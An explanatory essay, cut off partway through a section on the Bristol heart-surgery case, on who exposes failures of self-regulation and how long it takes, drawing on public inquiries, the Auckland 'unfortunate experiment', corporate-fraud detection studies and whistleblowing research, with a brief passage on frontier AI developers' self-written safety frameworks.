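# Who uncovers failures of self-regulation, and how long it takes

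## What self-regulation and public inquiries are

Under self-regulation, firms or professionals set, check or enforce the rules that bind them, or control the body that does so. Newspapers, lawyers, doctors and aircraft makers have worked under some version of it, and so do the companies that build the most advanced AI systems. Much of the best evidence on who discovers its failures, and when, comes from public inquiries. These are official investigations into matters of public concern, usually with legal power to compel documents and testimony. Some countries call them royal commissions.

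### Four forms of self-regulation

No sharp line separates self-regulation from regulation by the state. *Self-Regulation* (Ogus, 1997), a survey of the legal and economic literature, described two scales. One measures independence from government, and runs from rules private to a single firm to rules that a minister or public authority must approve. The other measures legal force, and runs from voluntary standards, through norms that a group enforces by shunning offenders, to rules backed by legal penalties. Many schemes fall between these extremes.

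One example of self-regulation is an industry complaints body such as the Press Complaints Commission, which covered British newspapers from 1991. It was the arbiter in what *The Leveson Report* (O'Callaghan, 2013) called "a loose form of self-regulation", and it handled complaints under a code that the press had written for itself. The Leveson Inquiry, a public inquiry into the press led by the judge Sir Brian Leveson in 2011 and 2012, concluded that the Commission was only a "reactive case-handler". Part of the problem was that when the Commission could mediate a settlement, it did not record whether the newspaper had broken the code, so nobody had an authoritative count of breaches. A body that works this way can miss a pattern of misconduct even if it settles every complaint it receives.

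Professions such as law and medicine discipline their own members, so a surgeon whose patients die too often may be judged first by other surgeons. The profession's body decides who is competent to practise, which *When Does Press Self-Regulation Work?* (Finkelstein and Tiffen, 2015) treats as a form of licensing. The body can also withdraw permission to practise.

Under delegated certification, a regulator lets a firm's own staff certify that its products meet the rules. American aviation has relied on this for decades. According to *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005), published by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the agency's predecessor began appointing individual engineers, inspectors and pilot examiners to act for it in the 1940s. In the 1950s the aircraft industry grew quickly and the agency lacked the resources to keep up, so it began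 delegating to manufacturers as organisations, partly to use their knowledge of their own products. Companies in the present programme typically perform functions for which they would otherwise have to go to the agency, according to the FAA's *Delegated Organizations* page. *FAA Updates ODA Procedures for Part 135* (2025), a notice from the aviation trade association NATA, describes an FAA order that will eventually reduce the number of individual designees in favour of organisations, on the ground that organisations are more efficient to manage.

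A firm can also write safety rules for itself and have its own staff check that they are followed. Legal writers often leave this form out because, as Ogus notes, they usually reserve the term "self-regulation" for constraint by a group. The distinction makes little difference to who detects a failure, since the people best placed to notice it work for the party at fault or alongside it.

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, mostly regulate themselves. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the best known. A developer's safety framework is its published set of rules for testing models and deciding whether they are safe to train, use or release. The company writes the framework, runs or commissions the tests, judges the results and can change the rules. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*,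 scored twelve of these documents against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Most of the companies used phrases like "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. The researchers concede that low scores may be natural in so young a field, and they graded what companies had written, which may differ from what companies do. Some laws now support the frameworks. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish one and provides for fines of up to $1 million for violating it, although Stelling and colleagues think it unclear what would count as a violation. In the European Union, a developer can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing a Code of Practice, which commits it to give the EU's AI Office a framework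 that meets set criteria. Even with these laws, and the incident-reporting duties that come with some of them, the companies still write most of the detailed rules.

### The case for it and the standard objection

The usual arguments for self-regulation are expertise, speed and cost. Practitioners know their trade better than officials do, which Ogus argues lets them write workable rules and spot breaches more cheaply. They can also amend informal rules without waiting for a legislature, and the industry pays for the scheme rather than taxpayers. But *Industry Self-Regulation* (2015), an OECD review of 23 consumer schemes, reports that some industries set up their schemes to keep the government from stepping in.

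There is some reason to expect honest enforcement. Where customers cannot judge quality before they buy, one careless firm damages the reputation of all the others, and the industry body then has a motive to discipline it. Finkelstein and Tiffen give the example of Australia's Market and Social Research Society, whose members depend on the public's willingness to answer surveys and so want to stop salespeople from posing as researchers. They count it as a measure of the society's success that the government exempted market researchers from the national Do Not Call register. (It exempted charities and political parties too, so the compliment may be a modest one.)

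One objection to self-regulation is that the checker gains from finding nothing. A finding costs money to put right, may bring in lawyers and regulators, and embarrasses colleagues. Economists speak of "regulatory capture" when a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees, and Ogus quotes John Kay's remark that with self-regulation, capture "is there from the outset". David Cameron, then Britain's Prime Minister, similarly called the Press Complaints Commission "institutionally conflicted because competing newspapers judge each other", in a passage that the Leveson Inquiry reproduced. The argument from reputation does not fully answer this objection, because an industry that fears for its good name has a reason to stop a rogue member and just as good a reason to do it quietly. Self-regulation can therefore catch wrongdoing without the public hearing of it.

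An Australian government taskforce said in 2000 that self-regulation was likely to suit cases where there is no strong public interest concern, the consequences of failure are small, and the market itself can fix the problem (criteria reproduced by Finkelstein and Tiffen). Heart surgery and passenger aircraft fail the first two criteria, and it is hard to see how frontier AI could meet them. The evidence that self-regulation succeeds is also weaker than it looks, because most of the schemes in the OECD review had not been independently evaluated, and the review left out areas where self-regulation had not been effective.

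### Failures and discoverers

A self-regulatory failure is serious harm or misconduct that the self-regulating body or firm missed, or found but did not correct. The discoverer is the person or body whose action first made the failure known outside the organisation responsible.

The Press Complaints Commission looked into phone hacking at the *News of the World*, a British Sunday tabloid whose staff listened to other people's voicemail, and reached conclusions that the Leveson Inquiry called discredited and that the Commission itself later abandoned. This was clearly a self-regulatory failure, but who discovered it depends on how the failure is defined. A court jailed one of the paper's reporters in 2007 after a police investigation, and *The Guardian* reported in 2009 that the practice went much wider. The police and those who complained to them are the discoverers if the failure is one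 reporter's crime, but *The Guardian* has the better claim if it is the newspaper's habit. An employee who warns only a manager does not count as a discoverer under this definition, however early the warning, which is one reason to measure the time before insiders notice separately from the time before the public learns.

### What a public inquiry is and what it can compel

In Britain, ministers decide whether to hold an inquiry. Under the *Inquiries Act 2005*, a minister may call one when events have caused or could cause public concern, or when people are worried that such events may have happened. The minister also appoints the chair, sets the terms of reference, and can suspend the inquiry or end it early. In Australia, the Governor-General acts on the government's advice and issues a royal commission under the *Royal Commissions Act 1902*, using a formal written order called Letters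 Patent.

Ministers therefore have a say in whether anyone examines their own departments. The Infected Blood Inquiry, which investigated how British patients came to receive blood products carrying HIV and hepatitis, objected to this, warning in its report that the discretion may fall to someone inclined "to be defensive of their own department" (quoted in Williams, 2026, *Public inquiries*). Ministers have nonetheless used the power often, setting up more than 30 statutory inquiries since 2005 by Williams's count. Other inquiries have no statutory powers. One of these, the Hillsborough Independent Panel, re-examined the deaths of 97 football supporters after a stadium crush and still brought out long-suppressed facts.

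In 2005, a parliamentary committee listed six aims of public inquiries: establishing the facts, learning from them, giving those affected some catharsis, reassuring the public, holding people to account, and serving the government's political needs. Williams argues that finding the truth has to come first because the other aims depend on it. That seems right, and finding the truth is also the aim that makes inquiries useful for studying how failures are detected.

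The chair of a British statutory inquiry can order a person to testify, write a statement or hand over documents. It is an offence to refuse without a reasonable excuse, or to intentionally conceal or destroy a relevant document during the inquiry. Chairs seldom need to use this power because, according to the explanatory notes to the *Inquiries Act 2005*, people have complied with the vast majority of informal requests. The power also applies to government. In *Rex (Cabinet Office) v Chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry* (2023), the Cabinet Office challenged a demand for unredacted messages and documents held by ministers and advisers, and lost.

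Australian commissions have stronger powers. Under the *Royal Commissions Act 1902* as it stood in March 2026, a witness who fails to appear or to produce a document can go to prison for two years, and one who knowingly gives false evidence on a material point can go to prison for five. Some commissions can ask a judge for a search warrant if they have grounds to think that someone would otherwise hide or destroy evidence. The largest difference concerns self-incrimination. A British witness may withhold whatever a civil court could not demand, whereas an Australian witness generally has to answer even when the answer is incriminating, unless proceedings over the same matter are already under way. In return, the courts cannot use that answer against the witness, except in a prosecution for an offence against the Act itself. No witness has to disclose a "secret process of manufacture", an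 old exception that a technology company might well try to use.

### Inquiries, trials and accident investigations

Such a bargain is possible because an inquiry is not a trial. A British panel cannot determine anyone's civil or criminal liability, although the *Inquiries Act 2005* lets it state facts from which readers will draw their own conclusions. A royal commission need not follow the rules of evidence, according to Carroll & O'Dea Lawyers' *Royal Commissions*, so commissioners can weigh hearsay that a court might exclude. A criminal court decides whether a particular defendant committed a particular offence, whereas an inquiry can spend months investigating why a letter went unanswered. Inquiries and prosecutions can also interfere with each other. Police had made more than 90 arrests by the time Leveson reported, and he explained in the Leveson Inquiry's executive summary that he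 had accepted "serious restrictions" on the evidence he could call to avoid prejudicing later prosecutions.

Accident investigators, such as those of the US National Transportation Safety Board, work for permanent agencies. They start within hours of a crash, concentrate on its causes, and aim to prevent another. A public inquiry begins only when a government decides to hold one, sometimes decades after the events. Its terms of reference can cover the regulator and the minister as well as the firm, and can include misconduct that never caused a crash.

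### Why inquiry reports are good evidence on detection

An inquiry panel can get the memo in which a nurse or an engineer first raised a problem, and question its recipients under oath about what they did next. A newspaper story or a court judgment usually won't include that memo or a list of who received it. The story establishes when the public learned of the failure, and the judgment sets out the facts the court needed for its verdict. A company that reviews its own conduct may have the same papers as the panel, but it chooses which to release.

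Panels often have instructions to look for earlier warnings that were not acted on. Leveson's terms of reference required him to consider how far there had been a failure to act on such warnings about the press. Over nearly nine months of hearings, his inquiry heard 337 witnesses in person. It also took written statements from nearly 300 others and put almost all of the evidence online. British law requires the minister or the chair to publish an inquiry's report in full, except for material that the law or the public interest requires them to withhold. Researchers can use these reports to reconstruct who knew what, and in which year, and can check the panel's reading against the exhibits where the inquiry has published them. But inquiries cover only failures that somebody had already exposed and that a government thought worth an inquiry, which biases any count of discoverers drawn from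 their reports.

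## Measuring who finds failures and how long it takes

To measure how long a failure stayed hidden, a researcher needs four dates: when the failure began (onset), when somebody in the organisation or profession first knew about it (inside knowledge), when people outside learned of it (public exposure), and when an inquiry, court or regulator concluded that it happened (official finding).

Three intervals lie between these dates. The time to notice runs from onset to inside knowledge, the time to tell runs from inside knowledge to public exposure, and the time to accept runs from public exposure to the official finding. The first two intervals add up to the detection lag, the period in which the public did not know.

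The lag should be measured in parts because the parts have different remedies. Better tests and records can shorten the time to notice, but they help little in a hospital where several doctors already believe patients are coming to harm and nobody outside has heard about it. National Women's Hospital in Auckland, New Zealand, was in roughly that position for more than a decade.

### National Women's Hospital, 1966 to 1988

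Herbert Green, an associate professor of obstetrics and gynaecology, believed that carcinoma in situ (CIS), a patch of abnormal cells on the neck of the womb, did not lead to invasive cancer. By the early 1960s world medical opinion held that it did, according to *Timeline of the Enquiry*. Coney, one of the journalists who prompted the later inquiry, summarises its findings there. Doctors normally removed the abnormal tissue by hysterectomy or by a cone biopsy, which cuts a cone-shaped piece out of the cervix. In June 1966 a committee of the hospital's doctors approved Green's proposal to follow a group of women under 35 without either procedure. The women would instead have a punch biopsy, which took a much smaller sample to confirm the diagnosis and left most of the abnormal tissue in place. Judge Silvia Cartwright, who led the inquiry, interviewed 81 women and found only one who knew she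 was part of a research project.

William McIndoe, who examined patients at the hospital with a colposcope (a magnifier for viewing the cervix), was objecting by 1969 at the latest. Three cases of invasive cancer had occurred by the end of that year, and Cartwright thought Green should have seen by then that the study was unsafe. McIndoe set out his concerns in a memorandum in December 1973, and the pathologist Jock McLean wrote another in May 1974. Both memoranda are appendices in the Women's Health Council's *The Cartwright Report Files*. A working party of hospital doctors looked into the complaints in 1975 but, in Cartwright's view, avoided the central question of whether the study put patients at risk of cancer. The hospital board had also known of the risks since 1975, through the hospital's medical superintendent.

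In 1984 McIndoe, McLean and two co-authors published the patients' results in a medical journal. Of 131 women who still had abnormal smears about two years after their first treatment or biopsy, 29 had developed invasive cancer, a rate 25 times that of women whose smears were normal. The paper caused no noticeable reaction at the hospital, and Cartwright learned that the dean of the medical school had not read it.

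Two people outside the medical profession, the journalist Sandra Coney and the academic Phillida Bunkle, began their research because of the 1984 paper, according to the Women's Health Council's *The Cartwright Inquiry*. They published their article in the Auckland magazine *Metro* in June 1987, and the government set up an inquiry within ten days. Cartwright's report, which the New Zealand Ministry of Health dates to 5 August 1988, concluded that the medical profession had "failed in its basic duty to its patients".

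| Interval | Preferred dates | Length | Alternative dates | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to notice | June 1966 to 1969 | about 3 years | June 1966 to December 1973 | 7½ years |
| Time to tell | 1969 to June 1987 | about 18 years | December 1973 to October 1984 | nearly 11 years |
| Time to accept | June 1987 to August 1988 | 14 months | October 1984 to August 1988 | nearly 4 years |
| Detection lag | June 1966 to June 1987 | 21 years | June 1966 to October 1984 | just over 18 years |

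The hardest date to settle is when insiders first knew of the failure. Cartwright wrote that the magazine succeeded 21 years after "the first oral and written challenge to the proposal", which would put that challenge in 1966 and reduce the time to notice to zero. But a colleague who disputes a plan before anyone has been harmed is predicting a failure, and hindsight tends to make such predictions look firmer than they were. By the end of 1969 there were cases of harm to cite. A stricter researcher might use McIndoe's 1973 memorandum instead, because it leaves no doubt about what its recipients had been told.

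It is almost as hard to say who exposed the failure publicly. Anyone with access to a medical library could read the 1984 paper, so if the hospital was the organisation responsible, the people who wrote the paper exposed the failure. If the whole medical profession was responsible, as Cartwright believed, the paper was still an internal warning, and Coney and Bunkle were the ones who exposed it. The second reading fits the evidence better, because doctors had three years to act on the paper and did not. But the journalists relied on insiders who had spent years assembling the figures, and a table that credits this case to "the media" would leave that out.

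Green's own publications added to the delay. In 1974 he reported that six of 96 women with persistently abnormal smears had developed invasive cancer. He had left out other women who developed it because he had decided, after a second look at their tissue samples, that the cancer had been there from the start. Ron Jones, a gynaecologist at the hospital and co-author of the 1984 paper, believes the internal investigation would have taken the matter more seriously if doctors had known this.

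The danger to patients varied over the 21-year detection lag. After the 1975 working party, new patients began to receive conventional treatment, although Green went on following some existing patients without it. Cartwright placed most of the inadequate treatment in the late 1960s and early 1970s. The internal objections therefore protected some women long before the public heard of them. But Cartwright also wanted 140 women recalled for treatment or advice. Nobody had tried to find these women while the matter stayed inside the profession, and the hospital could no longer locate some of them.

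### Was the inquiry right?

The historian Linda Bryder thinks this official finding was mistaken. In *A History of the 'Unfortunate Experiment' at National Women's Hospital* (Bryder, 2009), she says she began a general history of the hospital intending to rely on Coney's account, but changed her mind after reading the medical journals of the period. She argues that Cartwright, Coney and Bunkle took one side in a long-standing medical dispute over how to treat CIS, and that the women's health movement had the larger aim of bringing a male-run institution under control. She presents Green as a clinician who spared women the damage of surgery and treated gathering statistics as secondary. If she is right, there was no failure to detect, and the 21-year lag was a period of ordinary medical disagreement that a magazine turned into a scandal.

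Charlotte Paul, one of Cartwright's three medical advisers, wrote the fullest reply to Bryder. It appears on *University of Auckland*, a page of the Cartwright Inquiry website, which defenders of the inquiry run. Paul had withdrawn it from the *New Zealand Medical Journal* in 2010 after finding that the editors had invited Bryder to write the accompanying editorial. Her most damaging point is that Bryder quotes Green's 1966 proposal with an ellipsis, omitting the words that show he meant to follow women without treating them. Bryder also suggests that the gynaecologist Per Kolstad would have approved of the plan, but the article she cites describes leaving a patient with CIS untreated as "not justified". Bryder judges the study's safety partly from Green's published results, though she accepts that he had removed cases from them.

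Jones asked why so many of these women developed cancer if there was no experiment. Bryder answered that nobody can sort the patients cleanly into adequately and inadequately treated groups, and that the overall cancer rate was not high by international standards. McCredie, Sharples and colleagues (2008), in *Natural history of cervical neoplasia and risk of invasive cancer in women*, had already tried to sort them, with an Australian laboratory re-examining the tissue samples. Among 143 women who had only a punch biopsy or a similarly small one, the risk of invasive cancer over 30 years was 31%. Among 593 women whose first treatment was adequate or probably adequate, it was 0.7%. Bryder disputes the study's independence because Paul and Jones were both among the researchers. The women were not assigned to these groups at random, but only a very unusual selection of patients would produce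 a gap that large.

The replies are much more convincing. In 1990 a judge struck out an attempt to have the courts review Cartwright's findings. One of the two people who brought the case conceded that she had misunderstood what the judge had said about the 1984 paper. The dispute continued, and *Controversy 2012*, from the Cartwright Inquiry website, records another exchange, over a review of Bryder's book by the Cambridge professor Robin Carrell.

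Part of Bryder's case survives, and it affects the dating. If doctors of the 1960s were less certain about CIS than Cartwright implied, then McIndoe's objections of 1969 look more like suspicion than knowledge, which favours the later date of 1973. NZ Skeptics' *The Unfortunate Experiment* (2010) allows that the journalists, Coney and Bunkle, may have made a mistake in describing the study, but argues that Cartwright did not repeat it. It also reports that, among 25 women in Green's punch-biopsy series, nine of the ten whose smears stayed abnormal developed invasive cancer, compared with one of the 15 whose smears returned to normal.

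### Two biases in the known cases

The Auckland case proves that a lag of two decades is possible. It is harder to tell how common such lags are, because the cases researchers can study are not a fair sample of all failures.

Failures that are still hidden are missing from the sample, and these are disproportionately the slow ones. Suppose that 100 failures begin on the same day, and that each has a constant hazard of discovery of 0.1 a year. This means that those still hidden come to light at a rate of about one in ten per year. The true mean lag is then 1/0.1, or ten years. The share discovered within *t* years is 1 − e^(−0.1*t*), which after ten years comes to about 63 of the 100. The mean lag among those 63 is

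10 − 10e^(−1) / (1 − e^(−1)) ≈ 4.2 years.

A researcher who averaged the known cases after ten years would therefore conclude that failures surface more than twice as fast as they do.

The error grows if some failures are much harder to find than others, as they surely are. If 50 of the failures have a hazard of 0.2 a year and the other 50 have a hazard of 0.02, the true mean lag is 27.5 years. Within ten years, about 43 of the easy cases and nine of the hard ones come to light, and the mean lag across all these known cases is 3.7 years. That is slightly shorter than before, although the true mean has almost tripled.

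Inquiries bias the sample in the opposite direction, toward failures that lasted a long time, because governments call them for the worst cases and a failure that runs for longer usually does more damage. For fraud by employees and managers, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body, reports in *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) a median loss of $40,000 when the fraud came to light within six months and $1,115,000 when it lasted more than five years. A failure that a firm catches in its first month and corrects quietly will almost never lead to an inquiry, so the fastest discoveries are missing as well.

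If we crudely assume that the chance of an inquiry is proportional to the lag, and keep the original hazard of 0.1 for every failure, the two biases combine as follows.

| Years since the failures began | Discovered, out of 100 | Mean lag of all discovered cases | Mean lag of cases that get an inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39 | 2.3 years | 3.2 years |
| 10 | 63 | 4.2 years | 6.1 years |
| 20 | 86 | 6.9 years | 10.9 years |
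| 30 | 95 | 8.4 years | 14.4 years |

The true mean is ten years in every row, but the average from inquiry cases is too low for most of the first two decades and too high after that. A young industry therefore tends to look quick at finding its failures because the slow discoveries have not happened yet, whereas inquiries into an old profession may make it look slower than it is. Nobody knows the real hazard for surgery, newspapers or aircraft, so a researcher can use this table to judge which way an actual average is likely to be wrong, but not to correct it.

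Relying on inquiries also distorts the count of who discovers failures, because an inquiry usually needs a public outcry first, and journalists and campaigning victims are good at producing one. When an internal auditor stops a problem early, there is no outcry for a minister to respond to. Collecting every known case that meets a fixed rule gives a better measure of the share of failures each kind of discoverer finds, and researchers have done this most thoroughly for corporate fraud.

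### Who exposed large American frauds

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied the reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They started from shareholder class actions. Law firms file these almost automatically when bad news lowers a US company's share price, so an important fraud is unlikely to surface without one. The September 2009 version, the last before journal publication, describes how they cut a list of 2,171 suits to 216 cases.

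Most of the exclusions were meant to remove frivolous claims. The researchers kept only domestic companies with at least $750 million in assets, which left 501 suits. They then dropped suits that judges had dismissed, settlements under $3 million, and cases in which outsiders such as brokers were responsible for the wrongdoing, which left 230. They removed 14 more because the company could not have known at the time that its optimistic statements would prove wrong. The remaining 216 are strictly alleged frauds, since nearly all the companies settled without admitting wrongdoing.

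The researchers next read about 800 news articles per case to work out who had started each exposure, which was often not the person the public remembers. For the energy company Enron, they credit the Texas edition of *The Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee usually known as the Enron whistleblower, because the scandal was already breaking when her information came out. Two people coded each case independently, and the researchers recoded all of them a year later. Share prices fell by an average of 20% in the two days around the exposure, which suggests that they had usually picked the right event. They cannot rule out that employees secretly tipped off some of the journalists and analysts they credit, which they acknowledge would make employees look less important than they are.

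In about 30% of cases the company itself revealed the problem, mostly after a change of management or during a financial crisis. The researchers excluded these cases and based their percentages on the remaining 152. Employees exposed 17%, more than any other group. Short sellers, investors who profit when a share price falls, were next at 14.5%. Because short sellers rarely announce themselves, the researchers credited them when bets against the company had risen by an unusual amount in the three months before exposure. Financial analysts exposed about 14%, and shareholders and their lawyers only 3% each.

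The working paper with the same title (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2007) gave somewhat different figures. It used the larger set of 230 cases, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary (2007).

| Who exposed the fraud | 2007 working paper | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 19% | 17% |
| Industry regulators, such as those for drugs or energy | 16% | 13% |
| Journalists | 14% | 13% |
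| Auditors | 14% | 10.5% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator | 6% | 7% |

The ranking barely changes between the two versions. In both, employees lead, but no group exposes even one fraud in five. Auditors and the SEC, which have the clearest duty to protect investors, together expose a fifth or less in either version. The one change from weighting the cases by the size of fines and settlements is that the journalists' share rises to almost a quarter, presumably because a scoop about a famous company helps a journalist's career more than one about an obscure firm.

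Dyck and colleagues explain the pattern by what each group knows and what it stands to gain. Employees, industry regulators and analysts come across evidence in their ordinary work, whereas a securities regulator has to search for it. In the statistical model, a potential discoverer without direct access to inside information was 15 percentage points less likely to expose a fraud, although this effect disappeared when the researchers weighted cases by size. A financial reward raised the chance by 23 percentage points.

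The auditors' experience directly supports the objection that a checker gains from finding nothing. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client that year or soon after, compared with about 15% of auditors of fraudulent companies who did not expose the fraud and 5% of auditors of large companies in general. Those who exposed fraud did not win noticeably more new clients to make up for the loss. After the Enron scandal and the reforms that followed, auditors' share of exposures rose from 6% to 24%, so their earlier record seems to have depended a good deal on incentives and expectations that a legislature could change.

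Employees fared worse. Of those whose names became public, 82% said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or seen their duties change significantly. Colleagues who kept quiet might have fared even worse had they spoken, because those who came forward had decided the risk was worth taking.

### Industries with and without rewards

Under the US False Claims Act, employees and others who report a fraud against the federal government can receive between 15% and 30% of the money recovered. The reward matters most in industries that sell heavily to the government, and healthcare is the main example in the data. Employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds and 14% of those in other industries, a difference that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

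Dyck and colleagues tested three other possible explanations. Rewards might attract baseless accusations, but the proportion of frivolous suits was lower in healthcare than elsewhere. Employees in regulated industries might be more sensitive to wrongdoing, but they were no more likely to expose fraud once the model accounted for healthcare. Healthcare companies might have fewer layers of management, which would let more staff see what executives do. Companies with fewer layers did have more employee whistleblowers, but the healthcare effect remained.

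This is good evidence that money matters, although the percentages imply only about 17 healthcare frauds, of which employees exposed around seven. If employees had kept silent about three of those seven, the healthcare figure would have been 24%, and the gap might easily have been due to chance. Healthcare workers may also differ from others in ways that no measure of hierarchy captures, such as having professional duties to patients.

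### The frauds that nobody finds

These shares leave out frauds that stayed hidden. To estimate how many there are, the same three economists used the 2002 collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. Andersen's clients had to find new auditors at a time when investors, journalists and regulators were already suspicious of them, so any fraud at these companies was more likely to be discovered.

If Andersen's former clients had been committing fraud at the same rate as other companies, any excess in the frauds discovered among them must come from the extra scrutiny. If that scrutiny uncovered three frauds for every one found elsewhere, then normal conditions would expose at most a third of all frauds. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) use this comparison to estimate that only one-third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times, and infer that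 an average of 10% of large listed US companies commit securities fraud in any year. They describe the undetected share as a lower bound, since even intense scrutiny will have missed some cases.

The weak point is the assumption about Andersen's clients. The economists' 2009 paper cites evidence that the quality of Andersen's audits had fallen before Enron collapsed. If poor audits had allowed or attracted more fraud, then part of the excess reflects a higher rate of fraud among those clients, and the normal detection rate is higher than one in three. The estimate has also changed since a 2014 draft, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, which put detection at one-quarter and the share of companies engaged in fraud at one in seven. It seems safe to say that most large frauds went undetected, but the exact fraction is unreliable.

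If the one-third estimate is right, the 216 known cases imply a total of roughly 650. The share of cases uncovered by each type of discoverer describes only the detected third, and there is no reason to think the same shares would hold for the other two-thirds if they were found. For example, a fraud that two executives can run without staff will rarely be exposed by an employee and is also more likely to stay hidden.

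### Tips and durations in smaller frauds

The ACFE's survey covers a much wider range of cases, from padded expense claims to false accounts. Its 2026 edition draws on 2,402 frauds that the association's members investigated in 143 countries and territories between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips exposed 43% of them, internal audit 15% and management review 13%, and no other method accounted for more than about 5%. Employees provided 55% of the tips, so their tips exposed nearly a quarter of all the frauds. Most of the other tips came from customers and suppliers. Tips have been the most common means of detection in every edition since 1996.

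The typical fraud lasted 12 months before detection, down from 18 months in the 2016 edition, though the figure has not moved since 2022. A third ended within six months and 5% ran for more than five years. ACFE breaks the duration down by method and by the rank of the culprit:

| Group of cases | Median duration |
|---|---|
| Surveillance or monitoring detected the fraud | 6 months |
| A tip detected it | 12 months |
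| An external audit detected it | 18 months |
| The police notified the organisation | 24 months |
| An ordinary employee committed it | 8 months |
| A manager committed it | 14 months |
| An owner or executive committed it | 23 months |

Frauds lasted a median of 11 months at organisations with a formal channel for reports, such as a hotline or web form, and 17 months at those without one. The gap suggests that these channels may help, but organisations that set them up probably take fraud more seriously in other ways too. Comparisons of detection methods need similar caution, because monitoring tends to catch simple thefts and police notifications tend to involve complicated ones. The breakdown by rank is the most relevant to self-regulation. Frauds by the people who run an organisation lasted almost three times as long as frauds by their staff, as one would expect when the culprit also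 controls the checks.

This median of 12 months can't be compared directly with the 21 years in Auckland, because the two figures measure different intervals. The ACFE counts the months until the victim organisation found out, which is close to the time to notice. The comparable figure for National Women's Hospital is about three years. Most of these frauds never became public, so their time to tell has no end. After the discovery, somebody alerted the media in 1% of cases, and of the organisations that did not go to the police, 35% gave fear of bad publicity as a reason.

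The sample has its own bias because it includes only cases that a firm thought worth giving to a trained investigator and that the investigator chose to submit. It excludes undetected frauds, and therefore the longest durations.

### Why fraud is an imperfect guide to safety failures

Fraud requires intent, so at least one person knows about it from the start. Large frauds usually need several people, and Dyck and colleagues doubt that many could happen without employees knowing. A safety failure can happen without anyone knowing. Green appears to have believed that the women were safe. The evidence against him, a difference in cancer rates, became clear only when his colleagues went back through hundreds of patients' files. Fraud data are therefore of little use for estimating how long it takes to notice a danger that no one intended.

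The victims also differ. In the ACFE's cases, the victim is the employer, which loses money and wants the culprit caught. When a self-regulating body misses a danger, the victims are usually outsiders, and the body may be better off if they never find out. A company can count its missing money, and a customer who has paid a false invoice can check the books, but these outsiders may be unable to tell that anything went wrong. Cartwright found that most of the women she spoke to knew too little about their condition to have any basis for a complaint, and only a minority had grievances.

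Financial markets give people a reason to uncover fraud that is mostly missing for safety failures. Short sellers and analysts together account for more than a quarter of the exposures outside the companies in the American study, and they exist because bad news lowers share prices. National Women's Hospital had no shares to bet against, and a privately owned company, or a listed one whose safety record has little effect on its profits, does not attract this kind of attention either. Without these two groups, employees, journalists and regulators would account for a larger proportion of exposures, but more failures would probably go undiscovered.

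The findings about knowledge and incentives should transfer better than the percentages or the durations. People who see the evidence in their daily work are well placed to expose an unsafe product, just as they are to expose false accounts, and they have similar reasons to fear for their jobs. The two kinds of failure sometimes overlap. An employee of the power company Northeast Utilities brought one of the frauds in the American study to light after running into management's misconduct while trying to maintain operational safety standards.

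## Employees and professionals who raise the alarm

A whistleblower is an insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. More than 90% of private-sector whistleblowers first complain inside the company, according to evidence from A. J. Brown, an Australian professor, cited in *Corporate whistleblowing*, a chapter of a 2014 Australian Senate committee report. Warnings fail at every step of the process. The insider has to see the problem, decide to speak and tell a superior. Often the people responsible for the problem then judge whether the report is true. If they reject it, the insider can take it outside the organization, where it usually needs corroboration before anyone acts.

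### Seeing the problem and deciding to speak

Insiders usually recognize a failure gradually. At Bundaberg Hospital in Australia, staff began talking about the surgeon Jayant Patel within months of his arrival, before they had evidence of severe harm. *Why Talking Is Not Cheap* interprets this gossip as an attempt to make sense of what was happening, after which some staff made a formal report and others stayed silent. A single death after surgery usually has a plausible explanation, and a nurse who has worked in only one hospital may not know how often patients die elsewhere.

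People at this stage seldom think of themselves as whistleblowers. They tend to adopt the label only after somebody punishes them or nobody acts on their concern, as *Healthcare scandals and the failings of doctors* notes in a review of official inquiries. They are therefore unlikely to look up the whistleblowing law before they first talk to a manager, when it might help them most.

Fear of reprisal and a belief that speaking up is futile recur in the hospital research, according to *Speaking up as an extension of socio-cultural dynamics in hospital settings*, which covers seven hospitals. The feared reprisal is often quite small. In *Trade-offs between voice and silence*, an interview study of cancer staff, a third worried about consequences such as an angry reaction, a damaged relationship or a reputation for being "difficult". Several had complained before without result and saw no point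 in trying again. Anonymity does little to reassure staff in small departments, because colleagues can guess who complained, as British radiographers explained in *Workplace bullying, speak-up climate and perceived patient safety compromise among radiographers* (2026).

Punishing one employee for reporting misconduct can silence many others. An employee interviewed for *Breaking the silence* (2026) described a colleague who had reported a supervisor for verbal abuse. Nothing happened to the supervisor, but managers began documenting the colleague's every small mistake and passed them over for promotion. The employee said that "after that, nobody reports anything."

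Nobody has a reliable figure for how often whistleblowers face retaliation. *Whistleblowing as an anti-corruption strategy in health and pharmaceutical organizations* cites an earlier review that found little research on what share of healthcare whistleblowers experience it. Most of the named employees who exposed large American frauds said their careers had suffered, but all of their cases were public scandals. The rate is probably lower among people who only tell a manager.

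### Children's heart surgery at Bristol

In September 1988, Stephen Bolsin became a consultant anaesthetist at the Bristol Royal Infirmary in south-west England, which had national funding for heart surgery on babies. He soon noticed that operations took longer there than at the Brompton Hospital in London, and that children spent longer on the bypass machine, which does the work of the heart and lungs during surgery. *The Expression of Concerns by Individuals and Reaction to Those Concerns*, from the later public inquiry (the BRI Inquiry), traces whom he told and what they did.

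The figures that supported him were already circulating in the hospital. The unit's annual report for 1988 put mortality after open-heart surgery on children under one at 38%, compared with 22% nationally. The next report put it at 37.5%, twice the national rate. Nobody had a duty to respond to these reports, and the surgeons attributed the gap to their patients being sicker to begin with.

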